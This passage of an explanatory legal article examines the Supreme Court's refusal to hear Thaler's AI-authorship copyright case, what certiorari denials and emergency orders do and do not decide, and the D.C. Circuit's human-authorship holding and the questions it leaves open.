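A journalist could accurately write that the Court "affirmed" the judgment in *Vetter*, since the order uses that word, but would mislead readers without adding that too few justices were available. Adding "summarily" can mislead them further. In May 2025 the Court lacked a quorum in a copyright case against the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, and Bloomberg Government's *Five Justices Sit Out as Court Affirms Coates Copyright Win* (2025) reported that it had "summarily affirmed" the ruling in his favour. The article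 gives the lack of a quorum as the reason, but lawyers normally use "summarily affirmed" for a different kind of order, which does set a limited precedent.

Summary affirmances occur mainly in the few types of case in which the Court must decide the appeal. Many of these cases are about electoral districts. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 18 May includes one such appeal, a Mississippi voting case, under the heading "Appeal -- Summary Disposition", although the Court vacated that judgment instead of affirming it. In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), the Court explained that a summary affirmance approves the lower court's result but not necessarily its reasoning. Thaler had no right to such an appeal, so he had to ask for certiorari.

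### When an unexplained order affects other cases

In an emergency application, a party asks the Court to decide what happens while a lawsuit is still under way. *Blanche v. Perlmutter* was one. The White House had told Perlmutter by email that she was fired, and she sued. According to SCOTUSblog, a district judge refused to reinstate her during the lawsuit, but the D.C. Circuit reinstated her by two votes to one, and on 27 October 2025 the administration asked the Supreme Court to step in.

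*SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (Mount, 2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 the Court refused to let Trump remove Perlmutter from her job while her case continued. The words "for Now" are important because the Court did not decide whether the firing was legal.

The Supreme Court's emergency orders can affect people who aren't named in them, as the Court told lower courts in 2025. In May of that year, its order in *Trump v. Wilcox* let the president keep fired members of two agencies out of office during their lawsuits. *Trump v. Boyle*, in July, was about three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission whom the president had fired and a judge had reinstated. The Court said the judge should have followed *Wilcox*. It wrote that emergency orders are "not conclusive as to the merits", but they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like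 cases". *Equitable discretion* here means a judge's freedom to decide whether to grant remedies such as a temporary reinstatement.

The Court applied the same approach that August in *NIH v. APHA*, a dispute over cancelled medical research grants. It relied on an April emergency order about education grants to let the National Institutes of Health withhold the money for the time being. In an opinion that only Justice Kavanaugh joined, Justice Gorsuch added that lower-court judges are "never free to defy" the Court's decisions. The trial judge, William Young, later apologised from the bench and said he had not realised that emergency orders were precedent. Reporters' confusion is understandable if an experienced federal judge could be unsure about this.

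An order without reasons is harder to follow. In September 2025 the Court lifted limits on immigration stops in Los Angeles "with no explanation", as SCOTUSblog put it. Lower courts could see who had won, but had to work out for themselves which other cases were similar enough for the order to apply. Lawyers can disagree about which cases an order covers even when the Court has said more. In *Trump v. Cook*, another emergency application, the Court heard argument and let a governor of the Federal Reserve stay in office for the time being. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* describes the administration's later argument to the D.C. Circuit that this decision does not protect Perlmutter.

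None of this gives the denial in *Thaler* extra weight. *Boyle* is about orders that control what happens during a lawsuit, and the justices normally have to consider which side is likely to win before issuing one. They can deny certiorari without forming a view on that. The only application on Thaler's docket is No. 25A82, in which he asked for 60 more days to file his petition.

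## What a refusal to hear a case decides and what it leaves undecided

The denial made the D.C. Circuit's judgment against Thaler final, so the Copyright Office does not have to register his picture. The denial did not settle whether US law allows copyright in a work with no human author. The justices voted only on whether to hear the case, and a justice can vote either way on that without taking a view on copyright law.

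### Counting the votes

Under a custom called the *rule of four*, the Court takes a case if at least four of its nine justices vote to hear it. Deciding the case takes a majority, which is five votes if all nine take part. A denial therefore shows only that fewer than four justices voted to hear the case.

That number can be very different from the number who think the lower court was wrong. If three justices are certain it was wrong and vote to hear the case, but the other six vote against, the Court denies the petition. The Court would issue the same two-word order if all nine thought the lower court was wrong but voted against hearing the case because they would rather wait for one with clearer facts.

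A justice can also vote to hear a case that the lower court decided correctly, perhaps because courts elsewhere disagree and the country needs a single rule. One outside brief in Thaler's case, *Brief of Amici Curiae Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and Eagle Forum Education* (Schlafly, 2025), asked for roughly this when it called for review "even if the outcome below is correct".

The table gives some invented examples.

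| Justices who think the lower court was wrong | Votes to hear the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Denied |
| 3 | 3 | Denied |
| 9 | 0, because all nine want a better case | Denied |
| 4 | 2, because the other two expect to lose | Denied |
| 0 | 4, because lower courts disagree | Heard, and probably affirmed |

The fourth row describes what people at the Court call a "defensive denial". Four justices can force the Court to hear a case, but they need a fifth to win it. If they lose, a decision they dislike becomes precedent for the whole country instead of one part of it, so some of them may prefer to leave the case alone. Lazarus (2001) reported in *The Supreme Court's Voting Strategies* that several liberal justices of the 1980s openly admitted voting this way in cases about illegally obtained evidence. Justices who agree with the lower court can also vote to deny if they fear a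 reversal. So even when a justice's view of the merits determines the vote, an outsider can't tell from the denial what that view was.

### What the Court has told lawyers about denials

The Supreme Court has said for more than a century that refusing to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. In *United States v. Carver* (1923), unpaid suppliers of two government-owned steamships sued the government after the company that had chartered the ships went bankrupt. They relied partly on lower-court decisions that the Supreme Court had declined to review. Justice Holmes, writing for the Court, answered that a denial "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits of the case" and added that lawyers had been told this "many times". He saw no need to consider whether the earlier decisions helped the suppliers, and the Court ruled against them.

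Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the fullest explanation of what a refusal means in January 1950, in *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show*. A Baltimore court had fined broadcasters for airing reports about a murder suspect while he was in custody. Maryland's highest court threw out the fines on free-speech grounds, and the state asked the Supreme Court to restore them. The Court refused to hear the case, and Frankfurter attached an opinion, writing only for himself.

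Frankfurter listed reasons for a denial that have nothing to do with who is right. Some are technical, such as a late petition, a case the lower court has not finished with, or a decision that rests on state law, which the Supreme Court does not review. Others are matters of judgment, as when the justices find the question important but the record of facts "cloudy", or want other courts to examine the issue first. "Wise adjudication has its own time for ripening," he wrote. Justices may also vote against the same petition for different reasons, in which case the Court has no single reason for the denial.

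He also explained why the Court does not publish its reasons for refusing cases. In the previous three terms it had decided 701 cases and turned down 3,554 petitions, and he thought that explaining each refusal, however briefly, would take too much time. He wrote that nobody should suppose the Court meant to decide the free-speech question in the Maryland case "by refusing to adjudicate".

Frankfurter repeated the point nine months later in *Agoston v. Pennsylvania* (1950), where he quoted Holmes's sentence from *Carver* and complained that it was "not merely the laity" who took a denial as support for the lower court. In their survey of the Court's refusals, *What the Supreme Court Did Not Do During the 1950 Term*, Harper and Etherington (1951) agreed that he was technically right but guessed that not one person in a hundred thousand knew it.

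### How the Court chooses its cases

Under the Supreme Court's Rule 10, review is discretionary, and the Court grants it "only for compelling reasons". One such reason is a *circuit split*, a disagreement between federal appeals courts on the same important legal question. Another is a lower-court decision that conflicts with the Supreme Court's own precedents. The Court may also hear a case because it raises an important question of federal law that the Court has not yet settled. The list is not exhaustive, and the justices can refuse a case that fits it.

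Under the same rule, the Court rarely takes a case merely because a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule of law. A petitioner could convince all nine justices that the lower court was wrong without giving them a reason to hear the case.

The latest full figures are in the Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). In the term that began in October 2024, people filed 3,856 cases, nine per cent fewer than the year before. The Court heard argument in 73, or about one for every 53 filed. (The higher figures on the U.S. Courts website are well out of date.)

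The odds were low even for someone like Thaler, who had a lawyer and paid the Court's fee. About two thirds of the filings came from people who could not afford the fees, many of them prisoners. There were 1,329 paid cases that term, and even if all 73 arguments had come from that group, the Court would have heard only about one in 18 of them.

The figures for the following term, in which the Court refused to hear Thaler's case, are due on 31 December 2026. By 25 September, the Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* page listed 73 numbered opinions for that term, but this count includes unsigned opinions in emergency cases, so it cannot be compared with the number of cases argued.

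Since the Court refuses nearly everything, a denial is what an observer should expect whether the lower court was right or wrong.

### The reasons the Court was offered in Thaler's case

The government's brief gave the justices several of the usual grounds for refusing the case. It first defended the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Copyright Act, then raised considerations of the kind listed in Rule 10.

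These included the lack of a split among the appeals courts. Sauer and colleagues told the Court that no appeals court had reached the result Thaler wanted, and that two, the Seventh and Ninth Circuits, had rejected similar claims. The Seventh Circuit case was the one about the planted garden. The Ninth Circuit case, from 1997, concerned a book that its believers attributed to celestial beings, and the court said that copyright required "some element of human creativity".

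Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, argued in the petition that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning conflicted with decisions protecting photographs, since a camera also does much of the work of making an image. The government replied that nobody in those cases had named the camera as the author.

Replying to the government in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott (2026) conceded that there was no split. He said that there could not be one yet, because Thaler's was the first published refusal to register a work because of AI and the first court challenge to such a refusal. Abbott pointed instead to a conflict with the law of other countries. British law treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, and Chinese courts have protected some AI-generated images. Rule 10 does not list conflicts with foreign law, although the justices could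 have taken them into account.

Schlafly predicted that other circuits would "inevitably" issue rulings that conflicted with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, and urged the Court to act before they did. The prediction may be right, but it is also a reason to wait. Once other appeals courts have disagreed, the justices can choose between fully developed positions, which is the "ripening" Frankfurter described.

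Abbott also claimed a conflict with *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), a case about designs on cheerleading uniforms. The Supreme Court had said there that what matters is how a design looks, not how or why its creator made it. Abbott took this to mean that the Copyright Office could not reject a picture because of the method used to produce it. The government answered that *Star Athletica* was about when a design on a useful object can be protected, not who counts as an author. The government's reading seems more natural, because the Court assumed in the sentence Abbott relied on that the design has a creator.

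Thaler had considerable support for his argument that the question was important. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Prof. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid, Prof. Lawrence Lessig* (2025), 14 professors, researchers and lawyers warned that refusing copyright would discourage investment and fall hardest on small businesses, individual creators and people with disabilities. They also called the Copyright Office's guidance unclear. Thaler predicted in his petition that most commercial works submitted for registration would soon rely at least partly on generative AI.

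Sauer and colleagues argued that this case did not affect most of the works in question, though they did not deny that AI matters to the creative industries. They noted that between March 2023 and January 2025 the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, after looking at what the human applicants had contributed. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, described this as strategically narrowing the case to its unusual facts, which left the difficult questions about collaboration between people and AI for later.

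#### The dispute over Thaler's record

Lawyers call a case a good *vehicle* if it would let the Court answer a legal question without other problems getting in the way. In arguing over whether Thaler's case was a good vehicle, both sides relied on his statement to the Copyright Office that his machine made the picture autonomously.

Abbott thought the case was ideal because Thaler claimed no contribution to the image, so the Court could go straight to the legal question without working out how much the person and the machine had each contributed. Schlafly agreed, praising the "remarkable clarity" with which Thaler had presented the question. The government considered Thaler's claim a reason to refuse the case, because few people who use image generators say they contributed nothing, and an answer would help few of them.

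Abbott then weakened his own argument. In the reply brief, he denied that Thaler had disclaimed all human involvement. He said that the phrase about the work lacking a "creative contribution from a human actor" was the Copyright Office's, and that Thaler had conceded only a lack of *traditional* authorship. He also argued that Thaler should count as the author because he had programmed and used the system. But the D.C. Circuit had declined to consider this argument because Thaler had given it up before the Copyright Office. Although the case supposedly had no disputed facts, a justice reading the reply would have seen the two sides disagree about what Thaler had said and whether he could still argue that he was the author.

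Schlafly wanted a ruling on whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, but the D.C. Circuit had based its decision on the Copyright Act and expressly left the constitutional question open. The Supreme Court generally prefers to review questions that lower courts have already answered. Schlafly anticipated this problem and suggested that the justices could send the case back for the D.C. Circuit to address the constitutional question first.

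Lawyers put all of these arguments to the Court. The justices may have accepted some or none of them, and may have had reasons nobody had raised. IPWatchdog wrote that the Court was "following" the Solicitor General's call to deny the petition. The Court did deny it, as he had urged, but that doesn't show that the justices agreed with his reading of the Copyright Act, or even with his reasons for leaving the case alone.

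### The argument that denials are a signal

Some judges and scholars, including Justice Robert Jackson, have thought that the official position goes too far. In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a majority of the Court said that a federal judge reviewing a prisoner's conviction should give no weight to the Supreme Court's earlier refusal to hear the prisoner's case. Jackson wrote separately that some of his colleagues claimed a denial meant nothing and others that it meant "nothing much", and that neither position was realistic. Justices had begun to announce publicly when they disagreed with a denial, and he doubted lawyers would believe they went to that trouble over a meaningless act. He also observed that lower courts did attach importance to denials.

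Harper and Etherington pointed out that Jackson had made the same kind of mistake himself in a 1951 opinion, when he wrote that the Court had "in effect" confirmed a judgment by refusing to review it. They noted that he had carefully avoided the word "affirmed", but doubted that many lawyers would notice the difference. Several of the March 2026 headlines also used "confirmed", but without "in effect".

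In "The Meaning of Certiorari Denials" (1979), the law professor Peter Linzer accepted that a denial sets no precedent, but he argued that justices often consider the merits when they vote on a petition, and that denials can therefore give imperfect hints of their views. The Court's record lends this some support. It reverses well over half of the decisions it reviews, which suggests that justices are more willing to hear a case if they think the lower court got it wrong. If so, a refusal is slight evidence that they did not think the lower court was wrong.

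A supporter of this view could also argue that Thaler's copyright petition was the Court's third chance to object to the human-only rule if the rule troubled it. In 2011 the Court refused the garden case, leaving in place the Seventh Circuit's statement that authors must be human. In March 2023 Thaler asked it to decide whether an AI system can be an inventor under patent law, and it refused that petition the following month. Schneider found a "common thread" in the patent and copyright cases, that only human beings can be inventors or authors.

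The Supreme Court's refusals to hear Thaler's patent and copyright cases are weak evidence of a pattern in its views. The reasoning the two cases share comes from the agencies and appeals courts, which, unlike the Supreme Court, explained their decisions. The patent case also involved a different statute. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", whereas the Copyright Act does not define "author", so a justice could consistently think that Thaler was wrong about patents and right about copyright. If the copyright denial counts as a signal, so does the Court's earlier request for a response from the government, which was a slight sign of interest in the case.

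Even Jackson did not think a denial could answer a legal question for other people. He wrote that it should have "no significance whatever" as precedent. He thought the later judge in *Brown* should have taken account of the denial because it left the judgment binding on the parties to that case.

### Questions that the Court refused and later decided

If denials reliably showed what the justices think, the Court's later decisions would usually be consistent with them. Three well-known examples can't establish how often they are, but they show how treating a denial as evidence of the justices' views can mislead.

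The first case is from Harper and Etherington's survey. After an airliner crashed in Utah, a Chicago bank acting for the estate of one of the dead sued the airline in a federal court in Illinois. Illinois law barred its courts from hearing claims over certain deaths in other states, and the trial judge accepted this as a defence. The bank petitioned the Supreme Court, which refused to hear the case in 1951. In the same term, the Court ruled five to four in a Wisconsin case that a state could not shut out such claims. Harper and Etherington thought the bank's petition had probably failed because it had tried to skip the appeals court. They seem to have been right that the refusal was not a judgment on the merits. The bank then lost in the appeals court and petitioned again, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1952.

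The second took much longer. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the Court allowed states to convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous jury, which only Oregon and Louisiana did. It repeatedly refused defendants' requests to reconsider, including in *Bowen v. Oregon* (2009) and *Herrera v. Oregon* (2011). In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), it held by six votes to three that the Constitution requires unanimity.

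Four of the six justices in that majority (Thomas, Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor) were already on the Court when it refused to hear *Herrera*, and four votes would have been enough to take the case. If all four took part, at least one of them must have voted against hearing a challenge to a practice that he or she later voted to strike down. Lawyers who took the refusals as approval of non-unanimous juries had better grounds than anyone has for reading the refusal in Thaler's case that way, because the Court had ruled on the jury question in 1972 but has never ruled on whether a machine can be an author.

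In 2021 the Court decided that prisoners whose convictions were already final could not use *Ramos* to challenge them in federal court. Someone whose petition the Court had refused to hear in 2011 could therefore remain in prison after a verdict that would now be unconstitutional.

The third example best supports the opposing view. On 6 October 2014 the Court refused, without explanation, to hear appeals from five states whose bans on same-sex marriage had been struck down by three federal appeals courts. The rulings, which those courts had put on hold while the states petitioned, then took effect, and couples began to marry in Utah, Oklahoma, Virginia, Wisconsin and Indiana. Other states in the same three circuits followed within weeks. Many observers concluded that the justices would not have let this happen if they intended to uphold such bans later. In June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*,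 the Court held by five votes to four that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry.

The observers had predicted correctly, but the denials had not decided the question. A month later, in November 2014, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same-sex marriage bans in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. It knew about the denials but was free to disagree with the three other appeals courts because the Supreme Court had not ruled. Its decision created the circuit split that had been missing in October, and in January 2015 the justices agreed to hear the case.

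The marriage cases also show that a denial can have large practical effects without setting any precedent. Denial in those cases ended the delay in carrying out the lower courts' orders, which changed the law in force for millions of people. The denial in Thaler's case had no such effect, because the Copyright Office was already refusing to register works without a human author and continued to do so after 2 March 2026.

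### A prediction and a rule

Someone who calls a denial a signal is predicting how the justices would vote if they took the case. That prediction can be reasonable even when it is false to say that the Court has confirmed the human-authorship requirement, which is a claim about the law.

Some invented numbers show how much a denial might reasonably change a prediction. Suppose that, before 2 March, an observer thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a majority of the justices agreed with Thaler, and that the Court would refuse a petition like his 80 per cent of the time if a majority agreed with him and 95 per cent of the time if it did not. In 100 such cases, a majority would agree with Thaler in 20, and the Court would refuse 16 of those. It would also refuse 76 of the other 80. A majority would therefore have agreed with Thaler in 16 of the 92 refusals, or about 17 per cent.

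The observer should therefore lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about 17. Different assumptions would give a different figure, but the change stays small as long as the Court refuses most petitions of both kinds. The text of the Copyright Act and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning are much better guides to how the justices might rule than their refusal to hear the case.

A company deciding whether to build a business on purely machine-made pictures can reasonably use such a prediction. It might also expect the Court not to take a case on the subject until two appeals courts disagree, since that is the most common reason for taking one. But the denial doesn't help a judge decide the same question. If someone brings it to another court with a new application and a different record, the judge there will have the D.C. Circuit's opinion to consider, but no Supreme Court ruling on whether that opinion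 was right.

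## What the appeals court decided about works made by AI

On 18 March 2025, the D.C. Circuit held that the Copyright Act of 1976 protects only works "authored in the first instance by a human being". Thaler had named a machine as the only author of his picture, so the court ruled that the Copyright Office was right to refuse to register it.

The holding is narrower than the claim about "AI art" in many headlines, because it depends on who the author is, not on which tools the author used. Millett's opinion is 24 pages long and free to read on the legal website Justia. The holding is on pages 3 and 9, and pages 18 to 20 deal with works that people make with AI.

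### How the court read the Copyright Act

The Act does not define "author", so Millett inferred the word's meaning from how the rest of the Act uses it. She found six things Congress had assumed about authors and argued that none fits a machine.

| Subject | Rule in the Act | Why a machine does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists | A machine cannot own property |
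| Duration | Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine has no life or death to count from |
| Inheritance | When an author dies, the right to cancel certain transfers of copyright passes to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren | A machine has no spouse or heirs |
| Signature | An owner who transfers copyright must sign a document | A machine has no signature and no legal power to sign |
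| Nationality | Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile (legal home) | A machine has neither |
| Intent | Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work | A machine has no mind and intends nothing |

Some of these points are weak on their own. If an author's nationality makes no difference to protection, the nationality rule hardly shows that every author must have a nationality. The rule on duration has exceptions, such as works made for hire, where copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Millett thought these periods also approximated a human lifetime, and noted that the Act uses the same figures to presume an author's death when nobody knows the date. But Abbott later argued to the Supreme Court that a fixed term has nothing to do with anyone's life.

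Millett did not claim that any single provision settled the question. She wrote that an author need not have children or a domicile, and that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law stopped them from owning copyrights. That last example is hard to reconcile with her statement three pages earlier that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author. Her argument is stronger when the provisions are read together. Human beings have all the attributes that the Act assumes in an author and machines have none, so the Act "taken as a whole" makes most sense if authors are human.

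She also looked at the Act's references to machines, which appear throughout as things that authors use. The Act defines a computer program as a set of instructions for bringing about "a certain result", and it treats a machine as having an owner, who may service or repair it.

The history of the word "author" also supported requiring a human one. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the "crucial question" about computer-made works was whether they were basically human works, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". In 1973 the Office added a rule requiring human origin to its manual. The following year Congress set up CONTU, an expert commission on copyright and new technology. Its final report compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument". Millett inferred that Congress had this settled meaning in mind when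 it used "author" in 1976.

CONTU published that report in 1978, too late to have influenced the Act. Millett answered that it recorded what people already thought in 1976, and that nobody at the commission's earlier meetings had suggested that computers were authors. At the Supreme Court, Abbott also objected that the justices had refused in 1989 to treat Congress's silence about the word "employee" in the same Act as approval of earlier court decisions, and that they had held in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The 2024 decision does little to weaken the opinion, because Millett cited it herself and used the Office's practice as evidence of what "author" meant in 1976, not as an interpretation she had to accept. The 1989 decision is a stronger objection, but it affects only her historical argument, and she had put the text of the Act first.

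Two days after the ruling, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that the commission's view of computers might no longer be accurate. That may well be so, but the court was determining what Congress meant in the 1970s. Later advances in computing can't change that, though they are a reason for Congress to amend the Act.

### Thaler's arguments and the court's answers

Thaler argued that the natural meaning of "author" is not limited to people, citing a 2023 Merriam-Webster definition, "one that originates or creates something". Millett answered that interpreting a statute takes more than "a sympathetic dictionary definition", because judges have to work out how Congress used the word. Judges also presume that a word has the same meaning throughout an Act. So if "author" could mean a machine in the section on copyright ownership, it could also mean one in the section on an author's widow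 and children, where that makes no sense.

Thaler's argument from work made for hire was stronger. Companies and governments can be the legal authors of what their employees produce, so he argued that the Act already allows for authors who are not human. Millett's answer relied on the word "considered". The Act says an employer is "considered the author", and she took this to mean that a person creates the work and the law instantly transfers authorship to the employer. She wrote that Congress had been careful not to use "author" by itself for non-human entities.

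Abbott's reply brief cited two definitions in the Act that Millett had not discussed. The first covers works whose authors are "legal entities with headquarters in the United States". The second defines an anonymous work as one for which "no natural person is identified as author". The first shows that Congress sometimes called companies authors without adding "considered", so Millett overstated her point. But it does not help Thaler much, because a company can become an author by employing a person who creates something. The second helps him even less, because a work can have a human author who is not identified, such as a novel published without the writer's name.

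Thaler also argued that he was the author under the work-made-for-hire rule because the Creativity Machine was his employee. Millett rejected this because the Act protects only "original works of authorship", even when an employee makes them, and authorship has to start with a human being. The holding includes the phrase "in the first instance" because a company can be the author of a work, but only if a person created it.

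Howell had found practical problems with the same argument in 2023. The Act's definition of a work made for hire refers to an employee's work within "his or her employment", which implies a person. The definition's alternative requires a written agreement signed by both sides, and software cannot agree to or sign one.

Thaler also relied on property law, with Abbott arguing in the petition that the owner of an AI system should own its output just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Howell answered that the picture never had a copyright, so no rule about how property passes between owners could give one to Thaler. Sauer and colleagues added that Thaler might own any physical copies the machine produced, but that under the Act owning an object is separate from owning the copyright in the work it contains.

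Thaler argued that the human-authorship requirement would leave works made with AI unprotected and discourage people from making them. Millett replied that the requirement "does not impede the protection of works made with artificial intelligence". The author only has to be a person, such as someone who "created, operated, or used" the AI. She added that machines do not respond to financial incentives, while people can still seek copyright in what they make with AI.

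This answers only part of the objection. A company whose software produces thousands of pictures unattended will get no copyright in them, and so has less reason to invest in such software. Millett responded that if the rule ever held back creative work, Congress would be the right body to change it. She noted that Congress had left the rule alone since 1976, although courts had applied it more than once. Besides the garden case, she cited a Ninth Circuit decision that a monkey could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself.

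### The questions the court left open

The Copyright Office had also argued that the Constitution requires a human author, since it allows Congress to grant exclusive rights to "Authors". Millett did not decide this because the Act was enough to resolve the case. As Mayer Brown pointed out, basing the decision on the Act leaves Congress free to extend copyright later. A constitutional ruling would have prevented Congress from using its copyright power to protect works made entirely by machines. Crouch observed that the government's Supreme Court brief relied entirely on interpreting the Act, not the Constitution.

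#### How much a person has to contribute

The court did not decide how much a human must contribute for a work to qualify for copyright. Millett acknowledged disagreement about this. The Copyright Office had refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, even though the application named a human author. The Motion Picture Association had complained that a broad definition of generative AI might cover tools that film-makers already use. Millett called these disagreements "neither here nor there", because Thaler had named the machine as the sole author.

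The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Human Authors at the Center of Copyright?* predicted that the human-authorship requirement would have only a "thin" practical effect, because it only requires naming the AI's user as the author. That seems too optimistic for applicants. The *Zarya* refusal shows that an application naming a person as the author may satisfy the D.C. Circuit's holding but still fail at the Copyright Office. Millett neither approved nor criticised that refusal.

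Howell had also left open how much human input makes someone the author of an AI-generated work. She predicted that this issue would raise "challenging questions" but described Thaler's case as "not nearly so complex". Sauer and colleagues took the same view when they asked the justices not to hear the case.

Some older cases that Howell discussed suggest what a court might look for. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The 1997 case about a book attributed to celestial beings is a closer parallel to prompting. The Ninth Circuit found that copyright protected the book because people had chosen the questions they put to the beings and had selected and arranged the answers. Neither case decides whether typing prompts is enough, but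 both show that a person can be an author even when something else, real or supposed, produced much of the content.

Bishop (2026), the law professor whose brief the Supreme Court did not accept for filing, thought the question of machine authorship had "an easy answer". She wanted the justices to consider whether the Copyright Act protects people who create with generative software, the question most users of image generators would like a court to answer.

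#### Waiver

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the Creativity Machine. A ruling on this argument would have mattered to many more people, but the D.C. Circuit did not consider it because Thaler had *waived* it. A party can waive an argument, even unintentionally, by failing to make it at the right stage. In a case against an agency, this rule gives the agency a chance to address the argument before a court does.

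Howell found that Thaler had not made the argument to the Copyright Office. Thaler's opening brief on appeal disputed that finding in only one sentence, which said that Howell had misunderstood the record. Millett considered this too little to preserve the argument.

Abbott maintained that Thaler had raised the point in time. According to Abbott's petition, Thaler told the Office in September 2019 that he was the system's user and programmer, and that nobody else involved with it had a suitable claim to the copyright. Abbott added in the reply brief that the Office had to take such statements into account. But according to the petition, Thaler gave these facts to explain who should *own* the copyright. In the same request, he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship.

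The case is narrow because the D.C. Circuit declined to consider, and so did not reject, Thaler's waived argument that he was the author because he built and ran the image generator. Someone else who builds and runs one, or Thaler himself with another picture, could still apply to register a picture as its author, and the court's holding would not decide whether they were right.

### What Thaler said about his own part

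Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, but in Howell's court his lawyers wrote that it operated only at his direction. Howell noted that their briefs also mentioned prompting, and she wrote that the new statements "directly contradict the administrative record", the documents on which the Office had based its decision.

In the petition to the Supreme Court, Abbott wrote that Thaler had "specifically disclaimed a traditional authorial contribution", but also called him the user and programmer "who directed the AI to make the Work".

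Lawyers writing about the case also had trouble establishing how the image was made. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* originally stated that Thaler "provided prompts to his AI system" and did not edit the result. After speaking to Thaler, the firm updated the article on 11 March 2026 to report his statement that he had neither prompted the system nor altered the image. A copy on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' articles, has the original wording.

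Before the correction, readers of the article could have concluded that the court had refused copyright to a man who prompted an image generator, and that it would refuse everyone else who does the same. Thaler's account to the firm matches his 2018 application but not his lawyers' references to prompting. Neither court held a hearing to find out how he made the picture. The holding depends on his statement to the Copyright Office that the machine had worked autonomously.

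### Three images

Suppose three people each apply to register a picture of a lighthouse. The pictures could look almost identical, but the D.C. Circuit's holding covers only one of them.

Anna leaves an image generator running overnight and picks up the result in the morning. Her copyright application names the software as the author and claims no contribution of her own. Her application is like Thaler's, so the holding applies and the picture has no copyright, even though she owns the software and the computer.

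Ben revised a prompt dozens of times until he got the lighthouse he wanted. He did nothing else to the picture, and he names himself as the author. The holding does not decide his case, because he claims to be the human author that the Act requires. The Copyright Office would probably still refuse him, since its position is that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result. *Allen v. Perlmutter* challenges that position and was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Even if the Office refused him, it would be wrong to report that the D.C. Circuit had already ruled against people like him.

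Carla printed an AI-generated lighthouse and repainted most of it by hand, adding a new sky and figures on the rocks. The holding does not bar her claim, because she is a human being claiming copyright in her own painting. But her copyright might not cover the whole picture, because parts of the original lighthouse still show through the paint. The court did not decide how much a person must change AI-generated material before it counts as theirs.

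## How to work out who must follow the appeals court's decision

Suppose Anna, who named her software as the author of her lighthouse picture, challenged the Copyright Office's refusal to register it in a federal court in Washington, D.C. She would lose, because judges there have to follow the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In Denver she would probably lose too, but the judge would be free to disagree with that decision.

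Four questions show which rules apply to a particular picture:

1. Which court will hear the dispute?
2. What has the appeals court for that region held?
3. What has the Supreme Court held?
4. What will the Copyright Office do?

The Supreme Court's holdings override those of the regional appeals courts. But the Court has never decided whether a machine can be an author, so where someone sues can matter a good deal. Most people who make pictures with AI never go to court, and for them the Copyright Office's policy usually matters most.

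### Which court will hear the dispute

Someone who sues a federal official over an official act can usually file where they live, where the official works or where the main events took place. Thaler lived in Missouri but chose to sue in Washington. If he had sued at home, his appeal would have gone to the Eighth Circuit, whose decision would have bound the federal courts in Missouri and six other states.

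A copyright owner who sues a copier generally has to file where the copier can be found. An artist in Washington may therefore have to sue in California, and any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit. (If the lawsuit also includes a patent claim, the appeal normally goes to the Federal Circuit, but that court follows the regional court's copyright law.)

### What the region's appeals court has held

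The *judgment* against Thaler binds him everywhere. He cannot challenge the Copyright Office's refusal again in a Missouri court, because a party who loses a case may not bring the same claim twice. Nobody else who makes pictures with AI was a party, so the judgment does not bind them. The *holding* affects them only if their case comes before the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., or a later panel of the D.C. Circuit, both of which must follow it.

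The Supreme Court or the D.C. Circuit sitting en banc could overturn the holding in a later case. A D.C. Circuit panel could also drop the holding without an en banc hearing, by sending a draft opinion to all the court's active judges and noting in a footnote that they agree. The D.C. Circuit seems unlikely to change its position soon, since none of its judges called for a vote when Thaler asked for rehearing en banc.

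Everywhere else, the decision is persuasive authority. The law firm Knobbe Martens got this wrong when it wrote that the Supreme Court's denial "essentially applies this principle nationwide". The firm added that any change would probably have to come from Congress. But another appeals court could read the Act differently, and its reading would govern its own region. The Copyright Office does apply the human-authorship requirement nationwide, but it did so before Thaler sued.

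A judge in another circuit would have good reasons to follow the D.C. Circuit's decision. The panel was unanimous, it explained its reading of the Copyright Act in detail, and no other appeals court has disagreed. But the judge would first have to check what the appeals court for that circuit has already decided.

| Where the lawsuit is | Appeals court | Its closest decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | D.C. Circuit | *Thaler* (2025): the Copyright Act requires a human author |
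| California and eight other western states | Ninth Circuit | *Urantia* (1997): copyright needs some human creativity; *Naruto* (2018): an animal cannot sue under the Act |
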